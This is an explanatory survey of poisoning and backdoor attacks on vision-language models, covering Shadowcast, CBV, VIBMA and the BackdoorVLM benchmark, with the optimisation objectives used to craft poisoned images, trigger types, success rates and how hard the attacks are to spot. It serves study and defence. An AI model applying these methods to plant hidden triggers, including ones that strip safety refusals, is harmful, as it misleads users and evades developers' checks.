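# Clean-label and visual-trigger poisoning of multimodal language models, and how detectable the attacks are

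## How can altered training data plant a behaviour in a vision-language model?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use such models to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. The models learn from very large numbers of examples, many of which developers gather from the web or from crowd workers. An attacker who slips their own examples into that collection can change what the model learns. Security researchers call this data poisoning, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a poisoning attack broadly as one that takes place during training. A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker has altered or made for such an attack.

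Some of these attacks are easy to catch and others are very hard, largely because of how the models are built and trained.

### The three parts of the model

A typical vision-language model has a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The vision encoder divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The projector converts each of those vectors into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted image vectors and the word vectors of the question as one long sequence, and produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write this for an image $x$, a question $q$ and an answer $a$ as

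$$V = E(x), \qquad Z = P(V), \qquad p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [Z;\ \mathrm{emb}(q)]\big)$$

Here $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the projector, $f$ the language model and $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ the question's word vectors. The square brackets join the two sequences end to end. The parts differ greatly in size. One of the systems that Lee and colleagues built uses a projector of 50 million parameters to connect an encoder of about 400 million to a language model of 743 billion.

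The language model handles image vectors and word vectors in the shared sequence in the same way, so an image can set off a behaviour that was planted through text. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took models in which a particular word set off a planted behaviour, and computed small changes to an image that set off the same behaviour. They did not alter the model's parameters, and the text of the question was innocuous. A defender who monitors only the text can therefore miss the attack.

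### What visual instruction tuning optimises

A vision-language model learns how to answer largely through visual instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on triples of image, instruction and answer. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, a model called LLaVA and a dataset of 158,000 such samples. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images. The only human annotations were a few seed examples. So from the beginning, these datasets contained many answers that nobody had checked against the image.

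For $N$ triples, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid x_i, q_i)$$

Each training step makes the recorded answer more probable, given the image and the instruction. Only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. The loss doesn't measure whether the answer is true, so whoever writes the answers decides what the model is trained to say.

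Developers often train only some of the parts and freeze the rest, leaving their parameters unchanged. Liu and colleagues first trained the projector alone, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the projector and the language model together. The encoder stayed frozen throughout. *Byte Language Models* (2026) still follows that recipe, while *Read Before You Use* (2026) also freezes the projector and adapts only the language model. Large developers tend to train the encoder as well. For Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, Qwen (2025) first trained the projector alone and then unfroze everything for roughly two trillion more tokens of pre-training. Lee and colleagues likewise report that most current models are made by training the encoder and language model jointly. A frozen encoder is thus more typical of people who customise an existing model, and of most academic poisoning experiments,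 than of companies that build models from scratch.

### A hundred photographs of dented cars

Suppose a used-car marketplace fine-tunes a model to describe damage in sellers' photographs, using 10,000 honest triples of photograph, question and answer. A dishonest dealer who does some of the labelling adds 100 more. Each contains a photograph of a badly dented car with a small green sticker on the windscreen, an ordinary question about the car's condition, and the answer "light scratches, no repair needed".

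On the honest triples, training raises the probability of "severe dent" when the image vectors contain a dented door. On the dealer's triples, it raises the probability of "light scratches" for doors that look the same. If nothing distinguished the two groups, the model would mostly follow the majority, and its loss on the dealer's hundred triples would stay high. But the sticker appears in all of the dealer's pictures and none of the honest ones. A model that answers "light scratches" for dented doors only when the sticker is present gets a low loss on both groups, so training moves the parameters towards that behaviour. The finished model reports dents correctly unless the image contains a green sticker.

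The sticker is a trigger, a pattern in the input that switches the planted behaviour on. A planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present is called a backdoor. *Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) likewise explains that backdoors in a related family of models work because training picks up the correlation between the trigger and the attacker's target. The honest triples help the dealer by teaching the model to respond normally to cars without stickers, which keeps the backdoor hidden.

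A backdoor can be planted in a vision-language model with either the image encoder or the language model frozen. Wang and colleagues argue that visual backdoors are much harder to plant than textual ones, partly because the encoder is usually frozen. But *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, reports tests with about 1,000 poisoned samples beside 20,000 clean ones and a patch of visual noise as the trigger. The planted refusal appeared in 99.8% of triggered tests when only the encoder was trainable, and in 99.6% when only the language model was. A frozen encoder does restrict the attacker to patterns that its vectors already register, but a noise patch is evidently one of them, at least with that many poisoned samples.

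### Backdoors and targeted poisoning

The dealer could also poison the model without the sticker or any other trigger. If he sells only one make of car, he could add pictures of dented cars of that make with the same flattering answer. Any user who uploads a photograph of that make may then get the wrong answer. This is targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answers about an ordinary concept.

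In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) make the same distinction between data poisoning, which produces bad behaviour on benign inputs, and backdoors, which require a hidden trigger. In *Shadowcast*, a well-known example of targeted poisoning, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) made a model identify photographs of Donald Trump as Joe Biden in response to an ordinary question.

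Clean data play opposite roles in the two attacks. In the targeted attack, a correct triple about a dented car of the dealer's make directly contradicts his poisoned samples, because no sticker distinguishes them. Targeted poisoning should therefore work best where the clean set contains little about the targeted concept. The attacks also differ in how easily they can be detected. A model with a backdoor passes an ordinary test set because none of the images contain green stickers. The targeted error appears without a trigger, so anyone who tests that make of car and knows the right answer will find it, but testers may not think to check that make.

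Researchers don't always distinguish backdoors from targeted poisoning in this way. Jain and colleagues describe the "shadow-activated" backdoors of Yin and colleagues (2025), in which the bad behaviour starts whenever the model discusses a certain object. Nobody has to add anything to the input, so the effect on the user is the same as that of targeted poisoning. *BackdoorVLM* also includes Shadowcast among its backdoors. For detection, the name matters less than whether a user can set off the behaviour by accident.

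Both kinds of attack are older than vision-language models. NIST traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2017, *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, used small patches to plant backdoors in image classifiers, and Chen and colleagues did the same by blending a trigger into the picture. The poisoned images in such attacks usually had wrong labels, which a person checking the data could spot. Shafahi and colleagues avoided this in 2018 with a form of clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training images but leaves their labels correct. Their method, feature collision, slightly alters a correctly labelled image so that its internal vector is close to that of a picture of something else. Later attacks targeted contrastive image-text models such as CLIP, which learn to give matching images and captions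 similar vectors. Ishmam and Thomas report that Carlini and Terzis (2022) needed as few as 3 poisoned samples among 3 million, and that Yang and colleagues (2023) used 75 among 3 million. CLIP also supplied the vision encoder for LLaVA. When Xu and colleagues attacked vision-language models in 2024, they took their objective for altering images from the clean-label attacks on classifiers.

### What the attacker controls

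The car dealer's attack is a data-level attack because he can only add samples and doesn't choose the model, the loss or the number of training steps. In a training-level attack, the attacker runs the training and hands over the finished model, for instance as a free download.

*BackdoorVLM* describes both attackers with one objective. Written as a sum over $N$ clean and $M$ poisoned samples, it is

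$$\frac{1}{N+M}\left[\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_c(i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell_b(j)\right]$$

where $\ell_c$ is the loss on a clean sample, $\ell_b$ the loss on a poisoned one, and $\lambda$ the extra weight on the poison. A data-level attacker has to accept $\lambda = 1$ and the same loss for both kinds of sample. The only thing left to choose is the poisoned samples themselves, and their weight in training is simply their share of the data. A training-level attacker can raise $\lambda$, change $\ell_b$ or add further terms. BadToken, a training-level attack by Yuan and colleagues (2025), adds a term that holds the model's image vectors close to those of a clean copy, which limits the side effects.

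A data-level attack leaves evidence in the victim's own dataset, which a defender can examine, but someone who downloads a model after a training-level attack has no poisoned samples to find. Jain and colleagues describe an especially difficult case, from Liu and Zhang (2025), in which the attacker plants the backdoor in a vision encoder. Other developers then build that encoder into their own models, even though their own training data may be clean.

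### What the attacker wants

*BackdoorVLM* sorts backdoor attacks by aim into five groups: targeted refusal, malicious injection, concept substitution, jailbreak and perceptual hijack. The table describes each group in plainer words and gives the benchmark's test for it.

| Aim | What the model does when the trigger appears | What *BackdoorVLM* counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Forced refusal | Declines a request that it would normally fulfil | The answer matches a fixed refusal exactly |
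| Inserted text | Answers normally, then adds the attacker's words, such as an advertisement | The answer ends with a fixed phrase |
| Swapped concept | Names one thing as another in an otherwise fluent answer | "Banana" stands where "car" belongs |
| Removed safety refusals | Complies with a harmful request | The answer opens with a set phrase of compliance |
| False perception | Describes a picture chosen by the attacker in place of the real one | The answer names the Mona Lisa |

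These tests differ in both kind and strictness. One requires the model to output a fixed sentence regardless of the image, while another requires it to replace a car with a banana in an answer that still fits the question. If an attack succeeds 95% of the time at one aim and 70% at another, the gap may reflect the difficulty of the aim more than the quality of the attack.

Because these models produce free text, an attacker can also aim for something subtler than making them output a fixed string. Xu and colleagues trained models to describe junk food as nutritious, in coherent and relevant prose. Searching for a keyword can't show whether such an attack has worked, so they had another language model judge the answers. Its judgments matched those of human raters 99% of the time.

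### How researchers measure an attack

The attack success rate is the share of targeted test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. The targeted inputs are those with the trigger for a backdoor, and ordinary pictures of the chosen concept for targeted poisoning. The rate means little without a baseline, because an unpoisoned model may also give the attacker's answer. Before any poisoning, LLaVA-1.5 already met *BackdoorVLM*'s test for removed safety refusals on 35.6% of the harmful requests. One of Xu and colleagues' attacks aimed to make the model call video games good for physical health, but a model trained only on clean data did so for about half of the test images. Careful backdoor experiments also measure the rate without the trigger, which should stay near zero if the behaviour depends on the trigger.

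Clean performance is how well the model does on ordinary inputs. An attacker wants to preserve it, since a sharp drop would make the developer suspicious. *BackdoorVLM* compares poisoned models with the original model, so its figures mix the effect of the poison with the effect of fine-tuning itself. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on visual questions fell from 76.7 to around 75.2 after fine-tuning on poisoned data, while its captioning score rose from 106 to about 126, an improvement the poison is very unlikely to have caused. Xu and colleagues used a better control, a model fine-tuned on clean data alone, and found little difference between it and their poisoned models.

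The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned samples as a share of the training set, and authors differ over what they divide by. Xu and colleagues added 50 poisoned samples to 3,500 clean ones:

$$\frac{50}{3{,}500} \approx 1.43\% \qquad\text{or, against the whole set,}\qquad \frac{50}{3{,}550} \approx 1.41\%$$

*BackdoorVLM* added 200 to 20,000:

$$\frac{200}{20{,}000} = 1\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{200}{20{,}200} \approx 0.99\%$$

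At such low rates, it hardly matters whether the percentage is calculated from the clean set or the whole set. The difference grows as the rate rises. For example, 1,000 samples added to 20,000 are 5% of the clean set and 4.8% of the whole. The absolute number matters as much as the percentage, because a reviewer could come across any of the poisoned samples, and the lower of the two rates above represents four times as many of them. *BackdoorVLM* counts only the samples that contain both the trigger and the attacker's answer. For some aims, it adds companion samples that show the model when to behave normally. The rate excludes these, so the attacker's full contribution can be larger than the percentage suggests.

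Three measures describe how well a detector works. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. The same definitions apply when the detector examines models or user inputs instead of training samples.

Because poisoned samples are rare, a detector can have good true positive and false positive rates but poor precision. For example, a hypothetical detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% might screen a training set of 200 poisoned samples and 20,000 clean ones. It would flag 180 poisoned samples and 1,000 clean ones, so its precision would be about 15%. A developer with plenty of data may be willing to discard all 1,180, but one who wants a person to review each flagged sample will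 spend most of the effort on clean ones. If the false positive rate falls to 0.5%, precision rises to 64%. In both cases 20 poisoned samples stay in the training set, and these measures don't show whether 20 are enough to plant the behaviour. Ishmam and Thomas warn that contrastive models are so easy to poison that imperfect filtering may not protect them.

### Four places to look

A defender can notice an attack in the training sample, the finished model, the input someone submits when using the model, or the answer it returns. The developer has the dataset, but someone who downloads the model has only its parameters and behaviour. The operator of a service sees inputs and answers, while the user often sees only the answer. Calling an attack stealthy is therefore not very informative without specifying where a defender would look for it.

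The dealer's sticker attack shows how much easier an attack can be to detect at some points than at others. Anyone who compares the pictures in his training samples with the answers will see a crushed door described as a light scratch. The usual tests of the finished model don't reveal the attack, because no test picture has the sticker. In use, the sticker is visible in the photograph, but only someone who knows what it does has a reason to care. The answer reads like ordinary prose, and a buyer who hasn't seen the car has no reason to doubt it. If the attack forced a refusal instead, the user would notice at once that something was wrong, though perhaps not what.

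Defences rely on assumptions that hold in some cases and fail in others. According to NIST, methods that clean the training data assume that poisoned samples typically differ from regular ones. NIST also observes that attacks which degrade a model's overall performance usually show up in standard performance measures, since they cause a large drop. Backdoors and targeted poisoning leave most answers unchanged, so these measures don't reveal them.

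In Xu and colleagues' attack, each poisoned sample looks like an ordinary photograph of Joe Biden with a caption about him, so a reviewer who compares the two finds nothing wrong. The effect becomes apparent only later, when the model is shown a photograph of Donald Trump and misidentifies him.

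## What does "clean-label" mean when the label is free text?

Xu and colleagues call Shadowcast a clean-label attack because the text in each poisoned sample correctly describes the image. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists Shadowcast as dirty-label and reserves "clean-label" for attacks that change only the image of an existing training example and leave its text unchanged.

### Text that fits and text that nobody changed

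With image classifiers, the two definitions rarely give different results. A classifier's label is one entry from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". For that case, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which an attack is clean-label when the poisoned sample's label $\tilde{y}$ equals the original label $y'$, and dirty-label when $\tilde{y}$ is a different class that the attacker chose. A photograph of a dog normally has one correct entry in the list, so an attacker who changes the label also makes it wrong.

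Unlike a class label, a caption can be changed and still be correct. Many sentences accurately describe a photograph of a dog on a beach, and an attacker can replace one with another. Xu and colleagues define clean-label by whether the text fits the image, whereas Guo and colleagues define it by whether anyone has altered the text. It is clearest to call an attack clean-label if the text fits the image, and strictly clean-label if the original text is also unchanged. By these definitions, Shadowcast is clean-label but not strictly clean-label.

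The definitions suit different attackers. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who contributes complete image-text pairs, for instance by posting captioned pictures where a web crawler will collect them. Guo and colleagues assume one who publishes a poisoned dataset in a public repository. In either case, a reviewer who looks at one pair at a time would have no reason to suspect the text. A developer with a trusted copy of the original dataset could find rewritten captions by comparing the text, but could just as easily compare the image files, which a strictly clean-label attack does change. Leaving the text unchanged therefore helps the attacker mainly against defenders who check only the text.

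Guo and colleagues object that Shadowcast has to modify the text labels. This does limit the attack, because Shadowcast can't poison a fixed set of captioned images by altering the images alone. In the original experiments, though, there was no earlier text to modify. Xu and colleagues collected pictures from a web image search, had one model caption them, and had another rewrite the captions to stress the chosen concept.

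*Poison Once, Control Anywhere* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) calls its attack, VIBMA, "clean-text" and avoids the disputed term "clean-label". VIBMA targets vision-language models that operate phone apps. It alters screenshots but leaves the instructions and recorded answers unchanged. It therefore meets the strict definition of "clean-label", although Guo and colleagues leave it out of their comparison.

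The label can also come from someone other than the attacker. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) study image generators trained on human preferences. The attacker submits pairs of images, and annotators who don't know about the attack choose the better image in each pair. They choose honestly, but the image they prefer carries hidden features of a concept that the attacker wants the generator to produce.

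### How Shadowcast moves a description to the wrong concept

Let A be the concept that the model should get wrong, such as Donald Trump, and B the concept that it should name instead, such as Joe Biden. The attacker begins with a photograph of B, $x_B$, and a truthful text about it, $t_B$. The next step is to alter the photograph very slightly, so that the vision encoder gives it almost the same vectors as a photograph of A, $x_A$. With $E$ for the encoder and $x_p$ for the altered photograph, the published objective is

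$$\min_{x_p}\ \lVert E(x_p) - E(x_A) \rVert_2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \lVert x_p - x_B \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The expression on the left is the distance between the two sets of vectors. The one on the right is the largest change to any single colour value in the picture, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that change. Xu and colleagues set the limit at 8/255, so the red, green or blue value of a pixel can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A person still sees a photograph of Biden, which matches the text beside it.

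Such small changes are enough because the encoder's output depends on all the colour values together, and a picture has hundreds of thousands of them. Many tiny, coordinated shifts can add up to a large change in the vectors, while a person sees at most a faint texture. Duan and colleagues tested different pixel limits in their attack, which uses the same objective. As they relaxed the limit, the distance between the vectors dropped sharply, then levelled off once the limit reached about 8/255.

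The effect on training follows from the structure of the model. The language model has no access to the pixels. Everything it receives about the image comes through $E(x)$, so two images with nearly the same vectors get nearly the same answers:

$$E(x_p) \approx E(x_A) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(t_B \mid x_p, q) \approx p(t_B \mid x_A, q)$$

Training the model to produce the text about Biden for the altered photograph also makes that text more probable for the real photograph of Trump. The poisoned samples don't have to include any photographs of Trump. The attacker repeats this with many pairs of pictures so that the altered images cover a range of the vectors that photographs of Trump produce, and the vector of a new photograph of him is likely to be close to some of them.

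With this method, the car dealer could photograph a car with light scratches, describe it truthfully, and alter the picture so that its vectors resemble those of a photo of a crushed door. A reviewer who compared the picture with the answer would find nothing wrong.

This depends on the attacker's encoder producing vectors similar to those of the victim's encoder. In Xu and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker and victim used the same encoder, and it stayed frozen during training, which is the easiest case for the attacker.

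### Wrong names and wrong opinions

Xu and colleagues tested four tasks. Two were what they call label attacks, which aim to make the model name the wrong thing, such as Biden for Trump or a low-fuel light for a check-engine light. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave the false name and left out the true one. With 50 poisoned samples, equal to 1.4% of the clean set, LLaVA-1.5 gave the attacker's answer for more than 95% of new pictures of Trump and more than 80% of those of check-engine lights.

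In the other two tasks, B was more an opinion than an object. In one, the aim was to make the model call hamburgers and fries healthy, and the poisoned samples showed wholesome meals with texts about their vitamins and protein. In the other, the aim was to make the model credit video games with the benefits of exercise, and the samples showed children playing outdoors with texts about those benefits. Xu and colleagues call these persuasion attacks. They have no equivalent for a classifier, which can only err by choosing the wrong label from a fixed list.

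Free text can fit an image and still be slanted, which a one-word label can't. The texts in these samples fit their images but are noticeably insistent. One describes a platter of fruit and almonds as a "feast of healthy food" and lists the nutrients. One of the Biden samples describes him in a military uniform and compares his looks to Napoleon's. A reviewer would probably let a single text like this pass, but might react differently to several dozen with the same emphasis.

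Xu and colleagues asked 11 people to rate answers from a clean model, a model trained with 50 poisoned samples and another trained with 100. The participants completed 18 questionnaires of 30 answers each, scoring every answer from 1 to 5 for coherence and for relevance to the picture. Neither score fell much after poisoning, though relevance dropped slightly on the junk-food task. That drop may come from answers like one in the published examples, in which a poisoned model was asked about a picture of a hamburger and fries and answered that the meal contained broccoli.

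These ratings don't show whether the answers would change anyone's mind, because the instructions told participants to ignore whether the health claims were correct. Participants also rated only the finished model's answers and didn't inspect the poisoned training samples.

### An attack without a trigger

Shadowcast has no trigger. It is targeted poisoning, and it works on ordinary photographs that nobody has altered.

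Later papers often classify Shadowcast differently. *BackdoorVLM* lists it as an attack with an image trigger. In their comparison table, Guo and colleagues say it has a stealthy trigger. Wang and colleagues mistakenly describe it as an attack on image generators. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) comes closer because it separates Shadowcast from attacks with triggers. But it files the attack under "label poisoning", even though the deception is in the images rather than the labels.

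Misclassifying Shadowcast as a backdoor attack also affects measurements. A backdoor experiment compares the model's answers with and without a trigger, and it may include clean data that teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Shadowcast has no trigger, so the comparison is meaningless, and the clean data directly counteract the attack.

### CBV: changing only the image

Guo and colleagues designed a backdoor to satisfy the strict definition. It makes a model write "dog" where it should write "person", but only when the picture contains a trigger. The trigger is a universal perturbation, a single faint pattern that they can add to any picture. They compute it to push pictures away from their correct captions in CLIP's vector space, which gives the model a strong and consistent feature to learn.

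A dirty-label attacker would add this pattern to pictures of people and write "dog" in the captions. To get the same result, CBV keeps a clean picture's caption word for word and redraws part of the picture so that its features resemble those of a triggered image. During training, the model learns to associate those features with whatever the caption describes. For the swap from person to dog, the caption would presumably have to be about a dog already, though Guo and colleagues don't specify the pairing.

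The redrawing uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates the score, written $s_\theta$, which is the direction in which the picture becomes more like the natural images in the network's own training data. Guo and colleagues add two further terms to that direction:

$$s'_\theta = s_\theta + \lambda_I \nabla S_I\big(\phi(\tilde{x}), \phi(x_{\text{trig}})\big) + \lambda_T \nabla S_T\big(\phi(\tilde{x}), \psi(y_{\text{trig}})\big)$$

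$\tilde{x}$ is the current estimate of the finished picture, $x_{\text{trig}}$ is the triggered image, and $y_{\text{trig}}$ is a description of it. $\phi$ and $\psi$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, $S_I$ and $S_T$ measure similarity, and the two weights $\lambda$ set the strength of the two added terms. The original score keeps the picture natural, the first added term moves its features towards those of the triggered image, and the second moves them towards those of the description. On LLaVA-1.5, the description term raised the success rate from 74.5% to 85.8%. A mask confines the changes to the regions that matter most to the picture's subject, so the background doesn't change.

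To hide its changes, Shadowcast keeps every colour value within a fixed distance of the original, while CBV allows much larger changes as long as the result looks like a plausible photograph.

The table gives the success rates that Guo and colleagues measured on LLaVA-1.5 at a poisoning rate of 5%. They don't report how many samples they poisoned, or whether the 5% is a share of the clean set or of the whole set.

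| Attack | Text in the poisoned samples | Success, captioning | Success, answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four dirty-label attacks on vision-language models | Rewritten to carry the attacker's answer | 91.8–94.9% | 89.1–94.0% |
| Shadowcast, as adapted by Guo and colleagues | New text | 57.8% | 63.8% |
| CBV | Unchanged | 85.8% | 84.9% |
| Five older clean-label attacks on image or video classifiers | Unchanged | 7.4–11.5% | 5.4–10.2% |

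CBV comes within about ten percentage points of the dirty-label attacks without changing any text, and its results on three other vision-language models were similar. LLaVA-1.5's captioning score on clean pictures fell from 131.2 without an attack to 121.1 with CBV. This was the lowest score among the attacks compared, although several others were within a point of it.

The 57.8% figure for Shadowcast is harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues count a success when a picture with the trigger produces the target word, but Shadowcast has no trigger, and they don't explain how they added one. The figure therefore describes some modified version of the attack and isn't comparable to the 95% and 80% that Xu and colleagues measured on different tasks with unaltered test pictures.

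### Why methods built for classifiers fail

The five older attacks also keep their labels unchanged. Most use a substitute model to bring the features of correctly labelled pictures close to those of triggered ones, which is similar to how Shadowcast works. The attacks are effective against classifiers, but none reached 15% on any of the four vision-language models in the comparison.

The difference must come mainly from how the methods make the poisoned pictures, not from a weak trigger. When Guo and colleagues replaced CBV's trigger with plain noise, the attack still succeeded on 74% of captions, and with a simple patch it succeeded on 78%.

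Guo and colleagues attribute this to how much information the poisoned picture has to carry. A classifier needs only enough to choose one class from a list, so an attacker can succeed by shifting a picture's features across a single boundary, whatever else the picture contains. A vision-language model receives a separate vector for each patch of the image and writes whole sentences about objects, actions and surroundings. To swap "person" for "dog" in a caption about people at a dinner table, the model has to learn to link the trigger to one element of the scene while describing everything else as before. A picture that resembles the triggered image only in its overall class has too little information to teach the model that link. This explanation is plausible and fits the benefit CBV gets from a full description of the triggered image, but the experiments don't test it directly.

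VIBMA complicates the picture, since Wang and colleagues also borrowed their principle from work on classifiers and it succeeded. Their method imitates the effect that an openly poisoned sample would have on training. Each training step moves the model's parameters along a gradient, the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The attacker computes the gradient for a triggered screenshot paired with the harmful answer, then alters $P$ honest screenshots until their average gradient points the same way:

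$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = 1 - \cos\!\Big(\nabla_\theta \ell(x_{\text{target}}, y_{\text{target}}),\ \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta \ell(x_i + \delta_i,\ y_i)\Big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss and $\delta_i$ is the small change to screenshot $x_i$, whose recorded answer $y_i$ stays the same. If the two gradients align, training on honest answers moves the model in the same direction as training on the harmful one would. In one set of tests, the attack succeeded on 80.5% of triggered screenshots when the attacker had altered 10% of the training set, and on 87.4% when the attacker had altered 20%.

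Methods from classifier research can work on vision-language models, at least under conditions that favour the attacker. VIBMA's attacker has the same pretrained model as the victim and can compute gradients through all of it, including the part that generates the answer, whereas Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the victim's model. VIBMA also needs far more poisoned data, and its targets are mostly actions from a fixed set, such as opening an app or placing a call, which is closer to classification than captioning is. The hardest of its four tasks also scored the model's written explanation, which matched the attacker's in 68% to 80% of cases. On easier tasks that scored only the action, the attack succeeded in up to 95% of cases.

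### From car to banana

The results for Shadowcast conflict more sharply. *BackdoorVLM* tested whether the attack could make a model say "banana" where it should say "car", and the success rate was 0.0% on both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. According to the benchmark, Shadowcast was designed to swap concepts within a similar domain, such as two politicians or two warning lights, and doesn't carry over to concepts as far apart as cars and bananas.

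This explanation is plausible. A small pixel change may not bring a banana's vectors close enough to a car's, and even if it does, the model has to learn an answer that fits the rest of the scene very badly. Guo and colleagues' version of Shadowcast changed person to dog, which also crosses categories, more than half the time. That result doesn't refute the explanation, because they used five times the poisoning rate and an altered attack.

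Another explanation, which may be just as important, is the benchmark's clean data. For this task, *BackdoorVLM* keeps clean samples in which cars are correctly called cars. The stated purpose is to prevent the concept from drifting and to confine the planted behaviour to inputs with a trigger. That is sensible for a backdoor, but Shadowcast is meant to cause concept drift. As in the dealer's targeted attack, every correctly described car contradicts the poisoned samples. By contrast, the 3,500 clean samples that Xu and colleagues used are general images with descriptions, and probably few of them show Trump or a check-engine light.

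The number of poisoned samples doesn't explain the failure. The benchmark used 200, four times as many as Xu and colleagues needed, although those samples made up a slightly smaller share of the data. The scoring rule is also an unlikely cause, since both experiments required the false name to replace the true one. The 0.0% result shows that Shadowcast can fail completely on a common object, but it is unclear whether the distance between the concepts or the opposing clean data caused the failure. Repeating the test without the correctly described cars would help separate these two explanations.

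### Has anyone asked people to find the poisoned images?

Both attacks depend on pictures that a reviewer would accept. Xu and colleagues write that human inspection can't detect their poisoned samples, and support this with example images and their limit on pixel changes. Guo and colleagues also show examples, in which their pictures look clean and those from Shadowcast and two classifier attacks have visible noise. They also report scores for how similar each poisoned picture is to its original. Neither paper reports a blinded test, in which people judge pictures without knowing which are poisoned.

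The side-by-side images may be unfair to Shadowcast. Guo and colleagues applied a uniform "perturbation rate" of 0.1 to the attacks they compared with their own. If that is a pixel limit on a scale from 0 to 1, as such figures usually are, it allows changes of about 25 out of 255, whereas Xu and colleagues allowed 8. Some of the visible noise in the Shadowcast images could then come from the looser limit rather than the method.

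The similarity scores don't favour CBV either. One of them, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, falls as the average squared change to the colour values grows. Shadowcast's original limit guarantees a ratio of at least

$$20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{8} \approx 30.1 \text{ decibels}$$

CBV's pictures score about 23.8, which corresponds to an average squared change at least four times as large. On structural similarity, where identical pictures score 1, they reach about 0.7 with the mask and 0.55 without it. Guo and colleagues say they aim for natural appearance rather than closeness to the original, and report structural similarity only for reference. That aim is reasonable, since a reviewer seldom has the original to compare. But the scores measure closeness to the original, so they can't establish whether the pictures look natural to someone seeing them for the first time, which is what matters for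 this attack.

Each attack would need its own test, because the likely flaws differ. Shadowcast can leave a faint texture across the picture, while CBV redraws whole regions and could produce a badly formed hand or an odd texture on an animal's coat.

Human tests of related attacks don't all resemble a real data review. *Megatron* (2024), an attack on image classifiers, showed volunteers each poisoned picture beside its original, and over half of the poisoned pictures scored above 4.9 out of 5 for similarity. In a second test, the volunteers tried to pick the malicious picture from each pair. Having the original makes small differences easier to find than they would be in practice. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), which poisons image generators so that they insert a company's logo, used a test closer to a data reviewer's work. Its evaluators saw 25 poisoned and 25 original images in a mixed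 batch, one at a time, and decided whether to accept each one for training based on its quality, whether it matched its text and whether it seemed manipulated.

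## Which image triggers does a model learn, and which does it miss?

Many backdoor attacks on vision-language models are dirty-label attacks with a trigger in the image. With the same number of poisoned samples, one trigger pattern can make a model refuse almost every request while another has no effect.

### Six kinds of trigger

The oldest kind is the patch, a small block of pixels that covers part of the picture, like the dealer's green sticker. In *BackdoorVLM* it is a square of random noise, 30 pixels wide, whose position changes from picture to picture. A square that size covers about 0.8% of an image at LLaVA-1.5's input size of 336 by 336 pixels. A person can see it but may think the file is damaged.

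Blended lays a faint second picture over the whole of the first. The benchmark uses a drawing of Hello Kitty at one-fifth strength, so the result is

$$x' = 0.8\,x + 0.2\,t$$

where $x$ is the original picture and $t$ the drawing. A colour value can move by up to 51 on the scale of 255, more than six times the limit in Shadowcast. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, describe the change as barely perceptible. That seems generous, since the outline of the cat would probably show against a plain sky or wall.

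SIG adds a regular wave to the picture, changing colour values by up to 40. A person would see the wave as soft light and dark bands.

WaNet warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. A person would hardly notice the change without the original for comparison.

ISSBA uses a neural network to hide a short text string in an image's pixels. The noise that carries the string depends on the image, so it differs between poisoned samples. Zhang and colleagues class this trigger as invisible.

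ImgTrojan uses a whole picture as the trigger. The attacker replaces the original image with one fixed picture and pairs it with the planted answer. The picture itself looks normal, but a reviewer may notice that it is unrelated to the question or that it appears repeatedly.

### Twelve attacks under the same conditions

*BackdoorVLM*, published in November 2025, compares 12 attacks. Three put the trigger in the text, five in the image and four in both. The benchmark tests them on the open models LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, with the five aims described earlier. Its main experiments use 20,000 clean samples (captions, short questions and longer dialogues about pictures) and about 200 poisoned ones, equal to 1% of the clean set. The models train on this data for two passes with the vision encoder frozen.

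Some attacks don't work for every goal. ImgTrojan, for example, can't make a model swap one object for another in a description, because the picture the model would describe is gone. The benchmark doesn't include WaNet or ISSBA.

The table shows how often each trigger produced the forced refusal. It leaves out the fifth image attack, Shadowcast, which has no trigger.

| Trigger | What a person sees | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
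|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small square of noise | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Blended | A faint cartoon over the whole picture | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| SIG | Soft light and dark bands | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| ImgTrojan | An ordinary but unrelated picture | 99.9% | 94.9% |

None of these models gave the refusal when the trigger was absent, so the two successful triggers produced real backdoors.

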